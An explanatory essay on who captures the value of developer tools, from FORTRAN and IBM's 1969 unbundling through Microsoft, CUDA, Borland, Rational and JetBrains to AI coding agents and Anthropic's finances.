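# Who has captured the value of developer tools, from compilers to AI coding agents

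## What a developer tool is worth and how to measure who gets it

Developer tools are software that people use to write, build, test, store and run other software. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run. An integrated development environment, or IDE, combines an editor with tools for building code and finding faults in it. A toolchain is the whole set of tools that turns source code into a running program. A developer platform, such as the code-hosting site GitHub or Apple's App Store, is a service where people store, share, sell or run code on terms its owner sets. A coding agent, the newest of these tools, is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and corrects code with little step-by-step direction.

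A coding agent consists of an AI model and a harness, the software around the model that gives it files, commands and instructions. Different companies may own the two. A model maker trains the model, and a frontier lab is a model maker whose models are among the most capable. A reseller runs its coding agent mainly on models it buys from a model maker, usually paying by the token, the unit of text used to measure model use. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it without buying from the maker.

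Better tools make software cheaper. Depierre (2023), in *The Economics of Developer Tooling*, credits them with fewer bugs for the same money, faster writing, easier maintenance, and projects that nobody could have attempted before. Depierre estimates that an improvement of a few percent is worth billions of euros across the industry but only a few thousand to a single project, so small firms barely notice it and rarely pay for it. Only organisations with hundreds or thousands of projects can justify the expense alone, and even they may wait years for a return. The expense can be modest. Depierre estimates that Mozilla spent under $10 million over ten years on the team behind the programming language Rust. These are a practitioner's rough estimates, but they fit a pattern that economists have found well outside software.

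Several parties can gain when a tool improves. The toolmaker may profit from it, and so may sellers of complements. A complement is a product that becomes more valuable when another product gets cheaper or better, as a computer does when good compilers for it are free. The gains may also go to suppliers that sell the toolmaker what it needs, such as a model or computing power, to employers of programmers, to the programmers themselves, and to buyers of the software they write.

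### Surplus and the toolmaker's share

Suppose a tool is worth V to its user, sells at price p and costs c to provide. The surplus is V − c, what the tool is worth minus what it costs to provide. The user keeps V − p and the toolmaker keeps p − c. Value captured means the part of the surplus that a given party keeps, so the toolmaker's share is

(p − c) / (V − c)

If a tool is worth $100 a year to a user, sells for $5 and costs $1 to provide, the surplus is $99. The maker keeps $4 of it, about 4%, and the user gets $95. If a rival then offers an equally good tool for $2, the maker has to match that price to hold its customers, and its share falls to $1, about 1%. The tool is just as useful, but $3 per user has moved from the maker to the user. The lower price also attracts people to whom the tool is worth only $3. Each of them adds $2 of surplus, half of which goes to the maker. A price war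 can therefore increase the total surplus from a tool while ruining the firms that sell it.

The next-best alternative caps the price, often far below V. A programmer who can get $90 worth of help from a free editor will pay at most $10 for one worth $100, even if doing without any editor would put them out of work. Alternatives also make V hard to measure, because researchers can observe what people pay when they have alternatives but not what they would pay without them. Researchers instead use proxies such as hours saved multiplied by wages, or the cost of writing the tool again.

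The formula leaves out the cost of developing the tool. If a maker spends $1 million on development and has 200,000 users paying $5 each, it takes in $800,000 above its running costs and loses $200,000 overall, while its users gain $19 million. At a price of $2, it would need a million users to break even. For ordinary software, c is close to zero, so competition can push the price too low to recover the development cost.

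With coding agents, c is no longer close to zero, because every request uses computing power, and part of c may be another company's profit. Suppose a reseller charges $20 for an agent worth $100 to the user, and pays a model maker $15 for tokens that cost $8 to produce. Only the $8 is a real cost, so the surplus is $92. The user keeps $80, the model maker $7 and the reseller $5, even though the reseller has more revenue than the model maker.

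"The user" can mean several people with different interests. An employer buys the tool, and a salaried programmer works faster with it. The programmer may get higher pay or an easier week, depending on their bargaining position. If the employer's competitors buy the same tool, they may all cut their prices, and much of the gain then passes to the customers who buy the software.

### Why innovators often lose the profit

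In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece gave the standard explanation of why innovating firms often earn little from an innovation while customers, imitators and other firms in the industry benefit. He argued that who profits depends on how easily others can copy the innovation, who owns whatever else is needed to sell it, and whether the industry has settled on a standard form of the product.

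Ease of copying depends on the law and on the technology. A firm with an ironclad patent, or a secret that survives the sale of the product, has time to correct its mistakes and build whatever else it lacks, but most firms have neither. Teece's revised version of the paper, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, contrasts the formula for Coca-Cola syrup with the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for planning problems, which is almost impossible to protect. Many developer tools are nearly as hard to protect as the algorithm. Any competent team can learn from a published language standard what a compiler for that language must do, and a harness is an ordinary program that rivals can study and imitate.

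When an innovation is easy to copy, profit tends to go to the owners of complementary assets, Teece's term for whatever else a firm needs to bring it to market, such as factories, distribution, service, or the other parts of a system. Anyone can rent generic equipment, so its owner has little leverage. A specialised asset that few firms control is a bottleneck, and in the extreme case its owner could take all of the profit.

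Teece's main example is the CAT scanner, which the British company EMI brought to the United States in 1973. The machine required more training and servicing than hospitals were used to, and EMI could not provide them. General Electric and a smaller firm, Technicare, already sold medical equipment and had the staff and the reputation. Once the scanner was on the market, they could take it apart and learn from it. General Electric began taking orders in 1976, and by 1978 EMI had lost its lead. The collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescue by another company in 1979, the same year the scanner's inventor, Godfrey Hounsfield, shared a Nobel Prize.

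The remaining factor is the dominant design, the form of a product that a market settles on after a period of trial and error, like the Model T Ford among early cars. Before the market settles, firms compete on design, and an imitator who changes the product a little may stumble on the winning version. Afterwards they compete on price, and scale and access to complementary assets decide the outcome. An innovator can therefore have the right idea and still lose by committing too early to the wrong version of it.

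Teece's revised paper presents the IBM PC, whose components were unremarkable, as a follower's success, and mentions in passing that IBM licensed the operating system from Microsoft. Other manufacturers soon copied the machine. IBM had set the dominant design but didn't control its bottlenecks, the operating system and the processor, so much of the profit went to Microsoft and to Intel, which made the processor.

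Later research suggests a worse outlook for toolmakers. Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, writes that digital businesses often have quite weak protection against copying, and that the pioneers of "enabling technologies", which improve over time and help others to invent, typically keep a tiny fraction of the value. Compilers and coding agents fit that description of enabling technologies well. Gambardella, Heaton and colleagues (2021), in *Profiting from enabling technologies?*, explain why it is harder to profit from a technology with many uses. An inventor cannot foresee every use when drafting a patent, or watch every industry for infringers, and would need different complementary assets in each one. They cite Echelon, a Silicon Valley company that launched a networking standard for automated equipment in 1990. Tens of millions of devices came to use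 the standard, but another firm bought Echelon for $45 million in 2018.

Gambardella and colleagues also checked the argument against a survey of European inventors. Narrow inventions followed Teece's predictions, while broad ones gave more varied results. They present this as an illustration, not a full test, and the results may not apply to unpatented software because the sample includes only patented inventions. A weakness of the theory itself is that the decisive complementary asset is easy to identify once the winner is known but much harder to identify beforehand. The theory also ranks the parties without predicting how large each share will be.

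### How much innovators keep on average

The economist William Nordhaus made the best-known estimate of that share. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports his estimate that innovators in American business outside farming captured about 2.2% of the total surplus from innovation from 1948 to 2001.

Nordhaus used national totals rather than tracing individual inventions. When productivity rises, production costs fall. Buyers receive the whole gain if prices fall as much as costs. If prices fall less, the difference becomes profit above the normal return on capital, which Nordhaus calls Schumpeterian profit, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. He estimated it from how profits moved with productivity. Innovators took about 7% of the gain at first, and that profit then shrank by about 20% a year as others caught up.

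A simplified calculation connects those rates to the 2.2%. An innovation that saves $100 a year forever is worth about $1,110 today at a discount rate of 9%, chosen here to match Nordhaus's total. If the innovator keeps $7 of the savings in the first year and a fifth less each year after, its share is worth about $24 today, or 2.2% of the total. At a discount rate of 5%, the share drops to 1.4%. Most of the gain goes to others from the start, since even an innovator who kept $7 every year would get only 7% of the total. The share falls further, from 7% to 2.2%, because the innovator's advantage erodes.

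Nordhaus's 2.2% figure is rough. His total includes productivity gains from publicly funded research and from small improvements on the shop floor, which no firm could have sold. Some of what innovators earn goes to founders and engineers as pay, which a measure of profit misses. An average for a whole economy also hides enormous winners, and the data end before cloud computing and app stores gave software companies new ways to charge. On the other hand, official statistics record little of the benefit from free or much-improved products, and counting it would lower the innovators' share. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) extended the work to major industries and again found that innovators kept a minuscule fraction. Corrections might plausibly multiply 2.2% several times over and still leave innovators with a small minority of the gain. The figure is much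 less useful for predicting how much any one toolmaker will keep.

### Revenue, run rate, valuation and sale price

News about software companies usually reports revenue, run rate, valuation or acquisition price rather than surplus. Each of these four figures can be far from the value a company has captured. Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, is a convenient example because it filed a public prospectus (an S-1) in October 2026.

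Revenue is price multiplied by the quantity sold, before any costs. It is zero for a free compiler that saves its users millions, and large for a reseller that hands most of it to a supplier. Revenue also depends on accounting choices. Collins (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, points out that Anthropic books its sales through cloud marketplaces gross, counting the customer's full payment as revenue, including the part the marketplace keeps. This choice matters because the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*.

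Profit is a better measure, but the result depends on which kind of profit is used. Gross margin is revenue minus the direct cost of serving customers, as a share of revenue, so it ignores the cost of research. Operating profit deducts research too. In the quarter to June 2026, Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million, or 8% of revenue, after paying to train new models, but for the first half of the year it reported a net loss of $80.7 billion. Lorica explains that most of the loss came from non-cash adjustments to the value of convertible financing, which have almost nothing to do with what the company earns from its products.

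Run rate is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. Willison (2026) quotes a Reuters Breakingviews report, based on an unnamed source, that Anthropic multiplies 28 days of sales to customers who pay by use by 13, then adds a month of subscriptions multiplied by 12. For a fast-growing company, the result is far higher than its revenue in any year so far. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, but its actual revenue that year was $4.6 billion. By May 2026 its run rate had passed $47 billion. Willison (2026) also relays an anonymous account in Axios of a client that spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to set limits on its employees' use. If a month like that falls in the period used for the calculation, it adds about $6 billion to the run rate. A high run rate also doesn't guarantee later profit. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear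 it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company has committed to billions in computing costs while its customers can leave at any time.

A valuation is investors' estimate of all future profit, discounted to the present. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion when Fortune (2026) profiled it in December 2025. Six months later they valued it at $965 billion, and its projected second-quarter revenue was $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. That is about 22 times that quarter's annualized revenue, so nearly all of the valuation depends on profits the company has not made.

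Nordhaus gave an example of how wrong such expectations can be. Suppose a burst of productivity in the "new economy" of the late 1990s initially added $75 billion a year in surplus. If its entrepreneurs could keep 90% of the surplus, their companies would gain about $6 trillion in value, which is close to what the stock market added between 1995 and 2000. At the historical share of 2.2%, they would gain roughly $150 billion. Investors may have greatly overestimated how much of the surplus would go to companies, even if they were right about the technology.

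An acquisition price is what one buyer will pay for future profits and for whatever the purchase does for the rest of its business. If the buyer overpays, the sellers gain the excess at the expense of the buyer's shareholders, and it isn't part of the surplus from the tool. When the buyer pays in shares, the value of the payment also depends on the buyer's own valuation. Dina (2026) reported in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* that the rocket and AI company SpaceX had agreed to buy the coding-agent company Cursor for $60 billion in SpaceX shares. A low price can be just as misleading, and Echelon's $45 million was a poor guide to how much its standard had benefited the owners of all those devices.

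### Where the gain can go

A toolmaker, or someone else, can turn a tool into money or advantage through these channels:

- Giving the tool away to sell a complement, such as a computer, an operating system or a chip. The profit appears in the accounts of the other product.
- Selling the tool itself, by the copy or by subscription, and keeping p − c for as long as rivals allow.
- Sharing it as open source, which leaves most of the surplus with users, competitors included. Depierre cites an estimate that European companies' investment of about €1 billion in open source in 2018 had an economic impact of €65–95 billion.
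- Running a platform and charging for access to it, or to the customers it reaches.
- Reselling another firm's model inside a coding agent, and dividing the takings with the model maker.
- Using the tool oneself, so that the gain arrives as cheaper or faster work. When an AI lab does this to the research and engineering that produce better AI, the practice is R&D automation. The return may then take the form of AI development capacity, meaning the compute, staff, data and tools needed to build frontier models, long before it shows up as profit.

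## Compilers and editors given away to sell computers, systems and chips

Suppose a computer maker owns a good compiler. It could sell 100 licences at $100 each, for $10,000. Or it could give the compiler away, making programs for its computers cheaper to write, and sell 40 more machines as a result, at a margin of $500 each, for $20,000. Giving the compiler away would earn more than selling it if it led to more than 20 extra sales. The gain is hard to measure because sales records rarely show which customers would have bought a machine anyway.

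More generally, giving the tool away pays if

s × N × m > L

where N is the number of extra machines that customers buy, from any maker, because the tool is free. The owner's share of those sales is s, its margin per machine is m, and L is the licence profit it gives up. In the example, s is 1. If the compiler also works on a rival's machines, and half of the 40 extra buyers choose the rival, the owner makes only $10,000 and might as well have sold licences. On the other hand, if programmers already have a good free compiler from someone else, L is close to zero and the owner has little to lose.

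Joel Spolsky turned this reasoning into business advice in *Strategy Letter V* (2002). He argued that a company should try to "commoditize" its complements, driving their price down to what many sellers of indistinguishable goods would charge. This, he argued, was why large companies were paying programmers to write open-source software. IBM, for instance, was becoming a consulting company, and cheap business software left its clients with more to spend on consultants. *Laws of Tech*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, extends the argument to whole stacks of products. A smartphone needs chips, a radio, an operating system and apps, and no rule determines how their makers should split what the customer pays. A company that dominates one layer and encourages competition in the others can collect most of that money without the expense of owning every layer. Both writers chose their own examples,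 so their essays are more useful for understanding how the strategy works than for judging how often it succeeds.

### FORTRAN and the IBM 704

Before 1954, programmers wrote almost everything in machine language or in assembly language, a symbolic notation for the machine's instructions. *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (Backus, 1981) reports that programmers at a typical computer centre cost at least as much as the computer, which spent a quarter to a half of its time on debugging. If staff and machine cost the same, programming and debugging took between 62% and 75% of the budget. John Backus of IBM saw that this share would grow as computers got cheaper, and in late 1953 he proposed a compiler for the 704, IBM's next large scientific machine.

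Backus's managers paid for the work for five years without ever asking for a formal budget. His team told customers that the compiler would be ready in about six months, and kept giving that estimate until they finished it more than two years later. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) put the total at two and a half years and 18 person-years. In *Transcript of Presentation*, his 1978 talk on the project, Backus recalled that the computer scientist Alan Perlis used to ask why IBM had needed 25 person-years when one of Perlis's graduate students had written a compiler in a summer.

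The difference was mostly in the speed of the finished programs. Earlier systems that made programming easier had slowed the computer by a factor of five or ten, and Backus feared that customers would reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones. Development took so long because the compiler's output had to match the speed of skilled programmers' code. Customers bore some of the cost. United Aircraft lent IBM one of its best programmers, Roy Nutt, for two years, and North American Aviation let the team use its own 704 at night.

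In one early test, a programmer who had taken a one-day course wrote a job in four hours, using 47 FORTRAN statements that the compiler turned into about 1,000 machine instructions. He guessed that the job would have taken three days by hand. Backus and colleagues admitted that one job, chosen by the people who built the system, was weak evidence. Better evidence came a year later. In *Automatic Programming* (1958), Backus reported an average of seven instructions per statement, far fewer than in the early test. The Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs under contract, had kept careful records of many jobs and found that FORTRAN cut the cost of each working instruction by about three quarters.

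These figures can be used to estimate how the compiler affected computer sales. Suppose a customer spends $50 on programmers and $50 on machine time, half of it for debugging. If FORTRAN cuts the cost of programming and debugging to a quarter, programmers cost $12.50 and debugging $6.25, while the other $25 of machine time stays the same. The same work now costs $43.75, of which $31.25 is for the machine. A customer with no further problems to solve would therefore need less machine time than before, and IBM would lose revenue. But if the customer spent the savings on more problems of the same kind, its machine spending would rise from $50 to about $71. The main customers for the 704 were aerospace companies with big calculations to run, so IBM could reasonably expect them to use the savings for more computing.

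In April 1957 IBM sent the FORTRAN compiler to every 704 site at no separate charge, then spent months mailing out corrections. By the autumn of 1958, FORTRAN was producing more than half of the instructions for 66 machines. The 18 person-years spent on the compiler come to about three person-months per machine. About 265 sites with the smaller IBM 650 had asked for a version, although Backus didn't know how much they used it.

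This evidence doesn't show how many computers IBM sold because of FORTRAN. The customers who heard Backus's team describe it in 1954 and 1955 had already ordered their 704s, and most of them didn't believe the claims. Any gain in sales must have come mainly later, as customers outgrew their machines. By then other manufacturers were offering the language too, which Backus's team had not foreseen. A FORTRAN program was much easier to move to a competitor's computer than one in assembly language, so FORTRAN also made it easier for customers to leave IBM.

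### IBM's 1969 decision to charge for software

Until 1969 IBM did not charge separately for any of its programs. Hugh Williams and Burton Grad, who served on the task force that changed this, described the old system in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Hugh Williams and Burton Grad* (1985). Williams said IBM was charging for the programs "in the price of the hardware." IBM kept a catalogue of its own programs and of programs that customers had written and were happy to share. For the smaller machines, Grad said, a long catalogue helped sell them almost regardless of whether a particular program worked.

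Independent software companies could hardly compete with that. Their objections helped bring about a Justice Department antitrust suit, according to the Computer History Museum's *Software Becomes a Product*. Williams said that IBM acted mainly to head off the government, and would have waited another five years if it could have. Many people inside IBM doubted that software was a business.

IBM cut its hardware prices by 3% and began to charge for compilers and many other programs that used to come with the machine. The size of the cut caused an uproar. IBM still gave away its operating systems and its assembler, which it classed as essential to running the hardware. Williams said that an open market in operating systems would have been "totally disastrous" for hardware sales. IBM was legally required to make a profit on each program it charged for, so it could not underprice them to attract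 hardware customers.

Competitors quickly entered some of the new markets. Some took programs from IBM's free catalogue, added features and sold the result, and several companies did very well with databases. Total sales by US software firms rose from less than $0.5 billion in 1970 to about $2 billion in 1979 (Campbell-Kelly, 1995). Consumer prices nearly doubled in those years, so real growth was closer to twofold, and some of it came from the first personal computers.

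In compilers, by contrast, Grad recalled that there had "never been a lot of effective competition" from outsiders, because IBM's salespeople included a language in the standard proposal along with the machine. He remembered RPG II, the language for the small System/3 business computer, as the first of the priced programs to make money, since nearly everyone who bought the computer bought it too. Separate pricing had ended the giveaway, but IBM still reached the customer first. Williams saw something similar on the personal computers of 1985. They came with the BASIC language built in, and many buyers never considered which language they wanted, because another one, such as Pascal, cost an extra $100.

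The operating systems that IBM kept free carried no copyright or licence, so anyone could use them. From 1975 Amdahl, a company founded by a former IBM designer, sold large computers that ran these systems, so IBM was in effect paying to develop software that helped a rival sell hardware. In the late 1970s IBM began to license the systems and charge for them. The systems, which Williams called "marvelous moneymaking machines," had almost no competition.

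### Microsoft, from Visual Basic to Visual Studio Code

Microsoft had written the BASIC in the IBM PC, and by the 1990s it had an operating system, Windows, to sell as well as its languages. Visual Basic, released in 1991, let people make a Windows program by drawing its windows and buttons on the screen and attaching short pieces of code to them. Microsoft charged for Visual Basic but didn't depend on the money. As a hypothetical example, if a programmer with a $200 copy wrote an appointments program that led 1,000 dentists to buy Windows, at a profit of $40 each, Microsoft would make $40,000 on Windows. With FORTRAN, the organisation that used the compiler also paid for the computer, so the number of programmers limited the gain, whereas Visual Basic could increase Windows sales to people who would never program.

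The programs also depended on Windows components, so customers couldn't easily move them to another system, and nearly all of the extra sales went to Microsoft. A company that sold only tools, such as Borland, had no comparable income to support it in a price war.

*Developer Kings*, a 2001 opinion piece in eWeek, argued that Microsoft stayed strong through its own antitrust case because of the programmers it had won over with a tools-first approach. It also pointed out that the success of Windows had unintentionally helped Linux, the free operating system that became Microsoft's main competitor on servers. Windows' success had made Intel-based PCs cheap, many programmers took one home, and those PCs were ideal for running Linux.

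Microsoft seems to have used the same strategy with Visual Studio Code, a free editor it released in 2015, to sell its cloud computing service, Azure. *Code Editor Wars* (Stevens, 2019) argues that Microsoft wanted programmers to spend their day in its editor so that it could lead them to Azure, and notes that the editor makes building on Azure easy. Stevens wrote the piece for a company that sells software to measure programmers' work, and gives no figure for the resulting Azure sales.

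Visual Studio Code ties programmers to Microsoft's other products less than Visual Basic did, because it runs on Apple and Linux computers and programs written in it can run on Amazon's cloud as easily as on Microsoft's. But Microsoft gave up very little by making it free. Few programmers would have paid for another editor when they already had free alternatives such as Eclipse, an IDE that IBM had released as open source. Suppose the editor costs Microsoft $50 million a year and Azure keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of sales. Then $125 million in extra annual sales, well under 1% of Azure's revenue, would cover the cost. An increase that small would be worthwhile but impossible to detect in Microsoft's accounts.

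Microsoft has also helped a competitor, because most of Visual Studio Code's code is open source and Cursor built its product on it. Microsoft keeps some things back, including several of its own extensions and the use of its official extension marketplace.

### CUDA and the cost of leaving Nvidia

Nvidia designs graphics processing units, or GPUs, chips that do the same calculation on many numbers at once. Scientists who wanted to use early GPUs had to rewrite their calculations as graphics problems. CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007, let them write nearly ordinary code in the C language instead. Anyone can download its compiler, libraries and debugging tools for free, but Nvidia makes them only for its own chips.

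CUDA gradually becomes harder to leave. A student learns it on the Nvidia card in a gaming PC and takes the skill to a job. Programmers there write kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, and tune them to the memory and timing of Nvidia's chips. For standard operations such as multiplying matrices, they use libraries that Nvidia's engineers have already tuned. Other people's software comes to rely on the same libraries, which gives new programmers a reason to start with CUDA too. Old code usually runs on Nvidia's new chips. To switch to another maker's chips, a company has to translate its kernels, replace the libraries, recover the lost speed, check that the results are still right and retrain its staff.

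That cost limits how much extra Nvidia can charge. If a company needs 1,000 chips, and Nvidia's cost $30,000 each while a rival's equally fast chips cost $24,000, switching would save it $6 million. If moving its software would cost $10 million, the company would stay with Nvidia. A company that needs 10,000 chips would save $60 million for roughly the same moving cost, so it should switch. If a better rival toolchain cut the cost of moving to $3 million, even the smaller company would leave unless Nvidia lowered its price to about $27,000, so Nvidia could lose revenue even if it kept every customer.

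CUDA doesn't quite fit the slogan about commoditizing complements. Spolsky points out that even free software isn't a commodity if switching away from it takes money or effort. CUDA is free but has no interchangeable substitutes, and Nvidia benefits from both.

The companies that buy the most chips have the opposite interest, and several of them give away tools that make chips easier to swap. Facebook released PyTorch, a framework for writing AI models, and most people who use it never write a kernel. With some effort, the same PyTorch model can run on chips from Nvidia or its competitor AMD. OpenAI released Triton, a language for writing kernels that works on both companies' chips. Google has a compiler for its own AI chips, called TPUs. AMD offers a free toolkit with a language modelled closely on CUDA and a program that automatically translates much of the existing CUDA code. Gwern lists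 the contest between CUDA and its rivals as a case of commoditizing complements, and both sides are using free tools.

Coding agents can reduce the remaining cost, which is rewriting and tuning kernels. The work suits them well because an agent can run the old and new kernels on the same data, compare their answers and speeds, and try again. But a kernel can pass these tests and still give wrong answers on other data, or run fast only at the tested sizes. A company about to spend millions on a training run will want people to check the kernels. Agents also write CUDA, and they have far more published CUDA code to learn from than code for any other company's chips.

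By 2026 the largest buyers did not have to depend on CUDA. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as from Nvidia. Both began using these alternatives before coding agents could rewrite code for them, so their choices show what a large buyer can afford rather than what AI-written code has changed. Agents probably matter more to medium-sized buyers, which the cost of rewriting used to keep on CUDA. A university laboratory with twenty GPUs and ten years of CUDA code still has little to gain by moving. It is hard to tell from Nvidia's profits how much of its advantage from CUDA is left, because those profits also reflect the speed of its chips, its networking equipment and its ability to get enough chips made.

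### When a free tool doesn't pay its owner

Sun Microsystems, which sold computers, developed Java and gave it away, promising that a program written once in Java would run on any machine. Spolsky thought this was a strange goal for a hardware company, because it made Sun's computers easier to replace with cheaper ones. Such a company can lose margin on every machine it sells, including those it would have sold anyway. If Sun sold 1,000 machines at a margin of $500 each and had to cut the margin to $400 because of Java, it would need to sell 250 more to earn the same total margin.

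Spolsky grants that Sun may really have been trying to weaken Microsoft's hold on operating systems, but thinks this was not worth the damage to Sun's hardware business. He predicted in 2002 that Sun would end up with no advantage in either hardware or software, and Oracle bought what remained of the company at the end of the decade. Cheap Intel servers running Linux were also hurting Sun, and would have done so without Java.

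Sometimes the extra sales go to other companies. Stability AI funded the development of the Stable Diffusion image models and released them for anyone to run, hoping to sell hosting and customisation. Use of the models grew rapidly, but according to Gwern, few people wanted to buy those services from Stability, and the gains went to specialised competitors, companies that rent out GPUs, and hobbyists. Unlike Nvidia, or Microsoft with Windows, Stability had nothing to sell that was both necessary and hard to get elsewhere.

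Giving away a tool can also provoke a richer company to do the same. Netscape let individuals use its web browser for free, charged businesses for it, and planned to make its money on server software. Microsoft then made its own browser free for everyone, including businesses, to protect Windows. Netscape lost its browser income, and its server business did poorly. AOL later took over Netscape and dropped the server software that the free browser was supposed to help sell.

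Spolsky at first read Netscape's release of the browser's source code as an attempt to make the strategy cheaper. He then conceded that his argument was "a little bit tortured" and that the managers had more likely gone along with whatever their programmers wanted. The admission is useful because almost any giveaway can be made to look shrewd by finding a complement that the owner also sells. IBM's experience after 1969 is stronger evidence, since the company had to put prices on products it had always bundled. Customers paid for RPG II because they needed it to use a computer they had already chosen.

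## Tools sold for a price, and why few sellers stayed rich

A company with no computer, operating system or chip to sell has to make its money from selling the tool. Once sales have covered the cost of development, nearly all further revenue is profit, so a popular tool can make its owner rich quickly unless a rival starts a price war.

Unlike most customers, many buyers of developer tools could make the product themselves. Suppose programmers could write a good substitute for $5 million, and 100,000 people would use it. The substitute would cost $50 per user, so a seller couldn't charge much more than that for long unless its tool was better. For years sellers had some protection because strangers found it hard to organise and share the work, but open-source projects made that much easier.

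Programmers also rarely control the budget. A $200 tool might save one of them $2,000 of time a year, but the manager sees the invoice and not the saved hours. If getting approval takes three hours of staff time at $80 an hour, the approval costs $240, more than the tool itself. A seller can charge so little that programmers buy the tool themselves, as Borland did at first, or charge enough to fund salespeople who persuade managers, which is how Rational Software built its business.

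### Borland, from $49.95 to a fire sale

Borland, run by Philippe Kahn, released Turbo Pascal in November 1983 for $49.95, when other Pascal compilers for personal computers typically cost several hundred dollars. At the time, programmers wrote code in an editor, left it to run a compiler, ran a linker to join the compiled pieces, and went back to the editor to fix the first mistake. Kahn saw an opportunity in that cycle, according to eWeek. Turbo Pascal combined all the steps in one program, which needed only 29K of memory, according to a review quoted in Borland's advertising.

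Kahn also avoided middlemen. A former employee of the distributor Softsel recalls on Embarcadero's blog that Kahn stopped at the company's trade-show booth that autumn and said he wasn't looking for distribution. He was selling directly to programmers by post and through an advertisement in *Byte* magazine. Borland later advertised more than 250,000 users, and then more than 500,000 copies in *PC Tech Journal*, by which time the price had risen to $99.95. Depending on how many sold at each price, half a million copies would have brought in $25–50 million. If each copy saved its owner ten hours a year at $20 an hour, the owners would have gained $100 million a year.

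Owners of Turbo Pascal didn't have to pay again, so each new version had to compete with the copy they already had. Borland sold them extras, including a tutorial and "toolboxes" for databases, graphics and games. Microsoft also sold cheap compilers, and it had profits from Windows to support it. Anders Hejlsberg, who wrote the Turbo Pascal compiler, left for Microsoft in 1996 and later designed its C# language. Borland sued Microsoft in 1997, accusing it of hiring away 34 employees in 30 months, and the companies settled in 1999.

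Besides its problems in the tools market, Borland lost much of the database and spreadsheet business to Microsoft after paying about $440 million in 1991 for Ashton-Tate, a database company.

In 2006 Borland tried to sell its compilers and editors so that it could concentrate on software for managing large programming projects. It found no buyer, and that November it moved them into a separate unit called CodeGear (InternetNews, *Borland Finally Sells CodeGear*). In May 2008 Borland (2008) announced that Embarcadero, a database-tools company, would buy the unit for about $23 million. Desmond (2008), in *Borland Finally Finds a Buyer for CodeGear*, called this a "fire-sale price". Borland kept the money that CodeGear's customers still owed, about $7 million according to DragonSoft's blog post *News of the day* (2008). The same post puts CodeGear's first-quarter revenue at $12.2 million, so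 Embarcadero paid less than six months' revenue at that rate.

### Rational and the budgets of large companies

IBM paid about three times Rational's annual revenue to buy the company. It announced a price of about $2.1 billion in cash, or $10.50 a share (IBM, 2002), and Rational's revenue was $689 million in the year to March 2002. The deal closed in February 2003 (Taft, 2003, *IBM Completes Rational Acquisition*). At the same multiple, CodeGear would have sold for nearly $150 million.

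Rational estimated that more than 600,000 developers used its tools, so it took in around $1,150 a year per developer, including services. Borland had charged a one-time price of $50 or $100. Rational's customers included 98 of the 100 largest American companies, which bought tools for planning, testing and tracking versions of their programs. A manager of 500 programmers has a budget and gets the blame when a project is late. Once such a company has kept years of code in one system and trained everyone to use it, it won't replace the system to save a few hundred dollars per programmer.

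The European Commission's review of the merger, *Case No COMP/M.3062* (2003), gives market shares for 2001. Rational and IBM together had 32% of the world market for design tools and 38% for version management, though IBM's sales in both categories were small. The market for integrated tools for writing code was more fragmented. Microsoft led with 21%, IBM had 13%, and Borland had 4% in Western Europe, where small sellers shared 37%.

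Even Rational's position had limits. The Commission found that Rational's customers were mostly large, sophisticated buyers who combined tools from several suppliers, and that a customer's early choice of platform, such as Microsoft's or one based on Java, could largely determine which tools it bought later. IBM sold a Java platform, WebSphere, so some of the $2.1 billion it paid for Rational may have been for what Rational could do for WebSphere. Rational's shareholders also sold at a good time, because over the next decade free systems such as Git replaced much of the version-management software that companies had paid for.

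### JetBrains and the yearly subscription

JetBrains, a private company based in Prague, has sold programming tools since 2000, the best known being IntelliJ IDEA, an IDE for Java. It grew without outside investors. In 2015 JetBrains replaced one-off licences with subscriptions. After many customers objected, it agreed to let anyone who had paid for a full year keep using an older version after cancelling. Subscriptions give the company yearly income to put towards its yearly development costs, so it no longer depends on persuading owners to buy the next version.

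JetBrains became large by the standards of the trade. Its *Annual Highlights 2026* (2026) reports 12 million regular users and about 3.2 million paying customers for 2024, so roughly one user in four paid. Sedlák, in *Ruský softwarový fenomén s centrálou v Praze propouští kvůli AI*, puts the company's 2025 revenue at 16 billion Czech koruna (about $730 million), or around $230 per paying customer. After years of after-tax profits in the low billions of koruna, JetBrains made its first loss in 2025, of several hundred million koruna.

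It is unclear how fast sales were growing. JetBrains reports revenue growth of 25.69% for 2025, whereas Anderson (2026), in *JetBrains posts a loss (but revenue is up)*, gives 6.26%, with operating expenses up 26.5% and staff costs up 34.2%. The lower figure fits the loss better. If expenses rise by 26.5%, an operating margin of 16% falls to roughly zero with revenue growth of 6.26%, but hardly changes with growth of 25.69%. The two growth figures may cover different parts of the group.

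Either way, revenue rose, so the immediate cause of the loss was higher spending. Sedlák blames AI tools, which reduce the need for a traditional IDE and have pushed JetBrains to spend on its own models and on servers with Nvidia chips. Anderson quotes a company representative who played down one part of that spending, saying only 30 to 40 people work on its coding agent, Junie. Anderson also found many programmers online who said they were cancelling because agents had replaced their IDE, though people who comment on such news aren't a representative sample.

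On December 2, 2026, JetBrains offered staff money to leave, and its chief executive, Kirill Skrygan, said it would have "a smaller team overall" (Faisal, 2026, *JetBrains Offers Staff Voluntary Exits as AI Reshapes How Software Is Built*). JetBrains will raise subscription prices in February 2027. It is also selling products for running and checking other companies' agents, and argued when announcing them that agentic development "hasn't changed what it costs to be wrong" (JetBrains, 2026). In chip design, mistakes are so expensive that toolmakers have built a very profitable business on preventing them.

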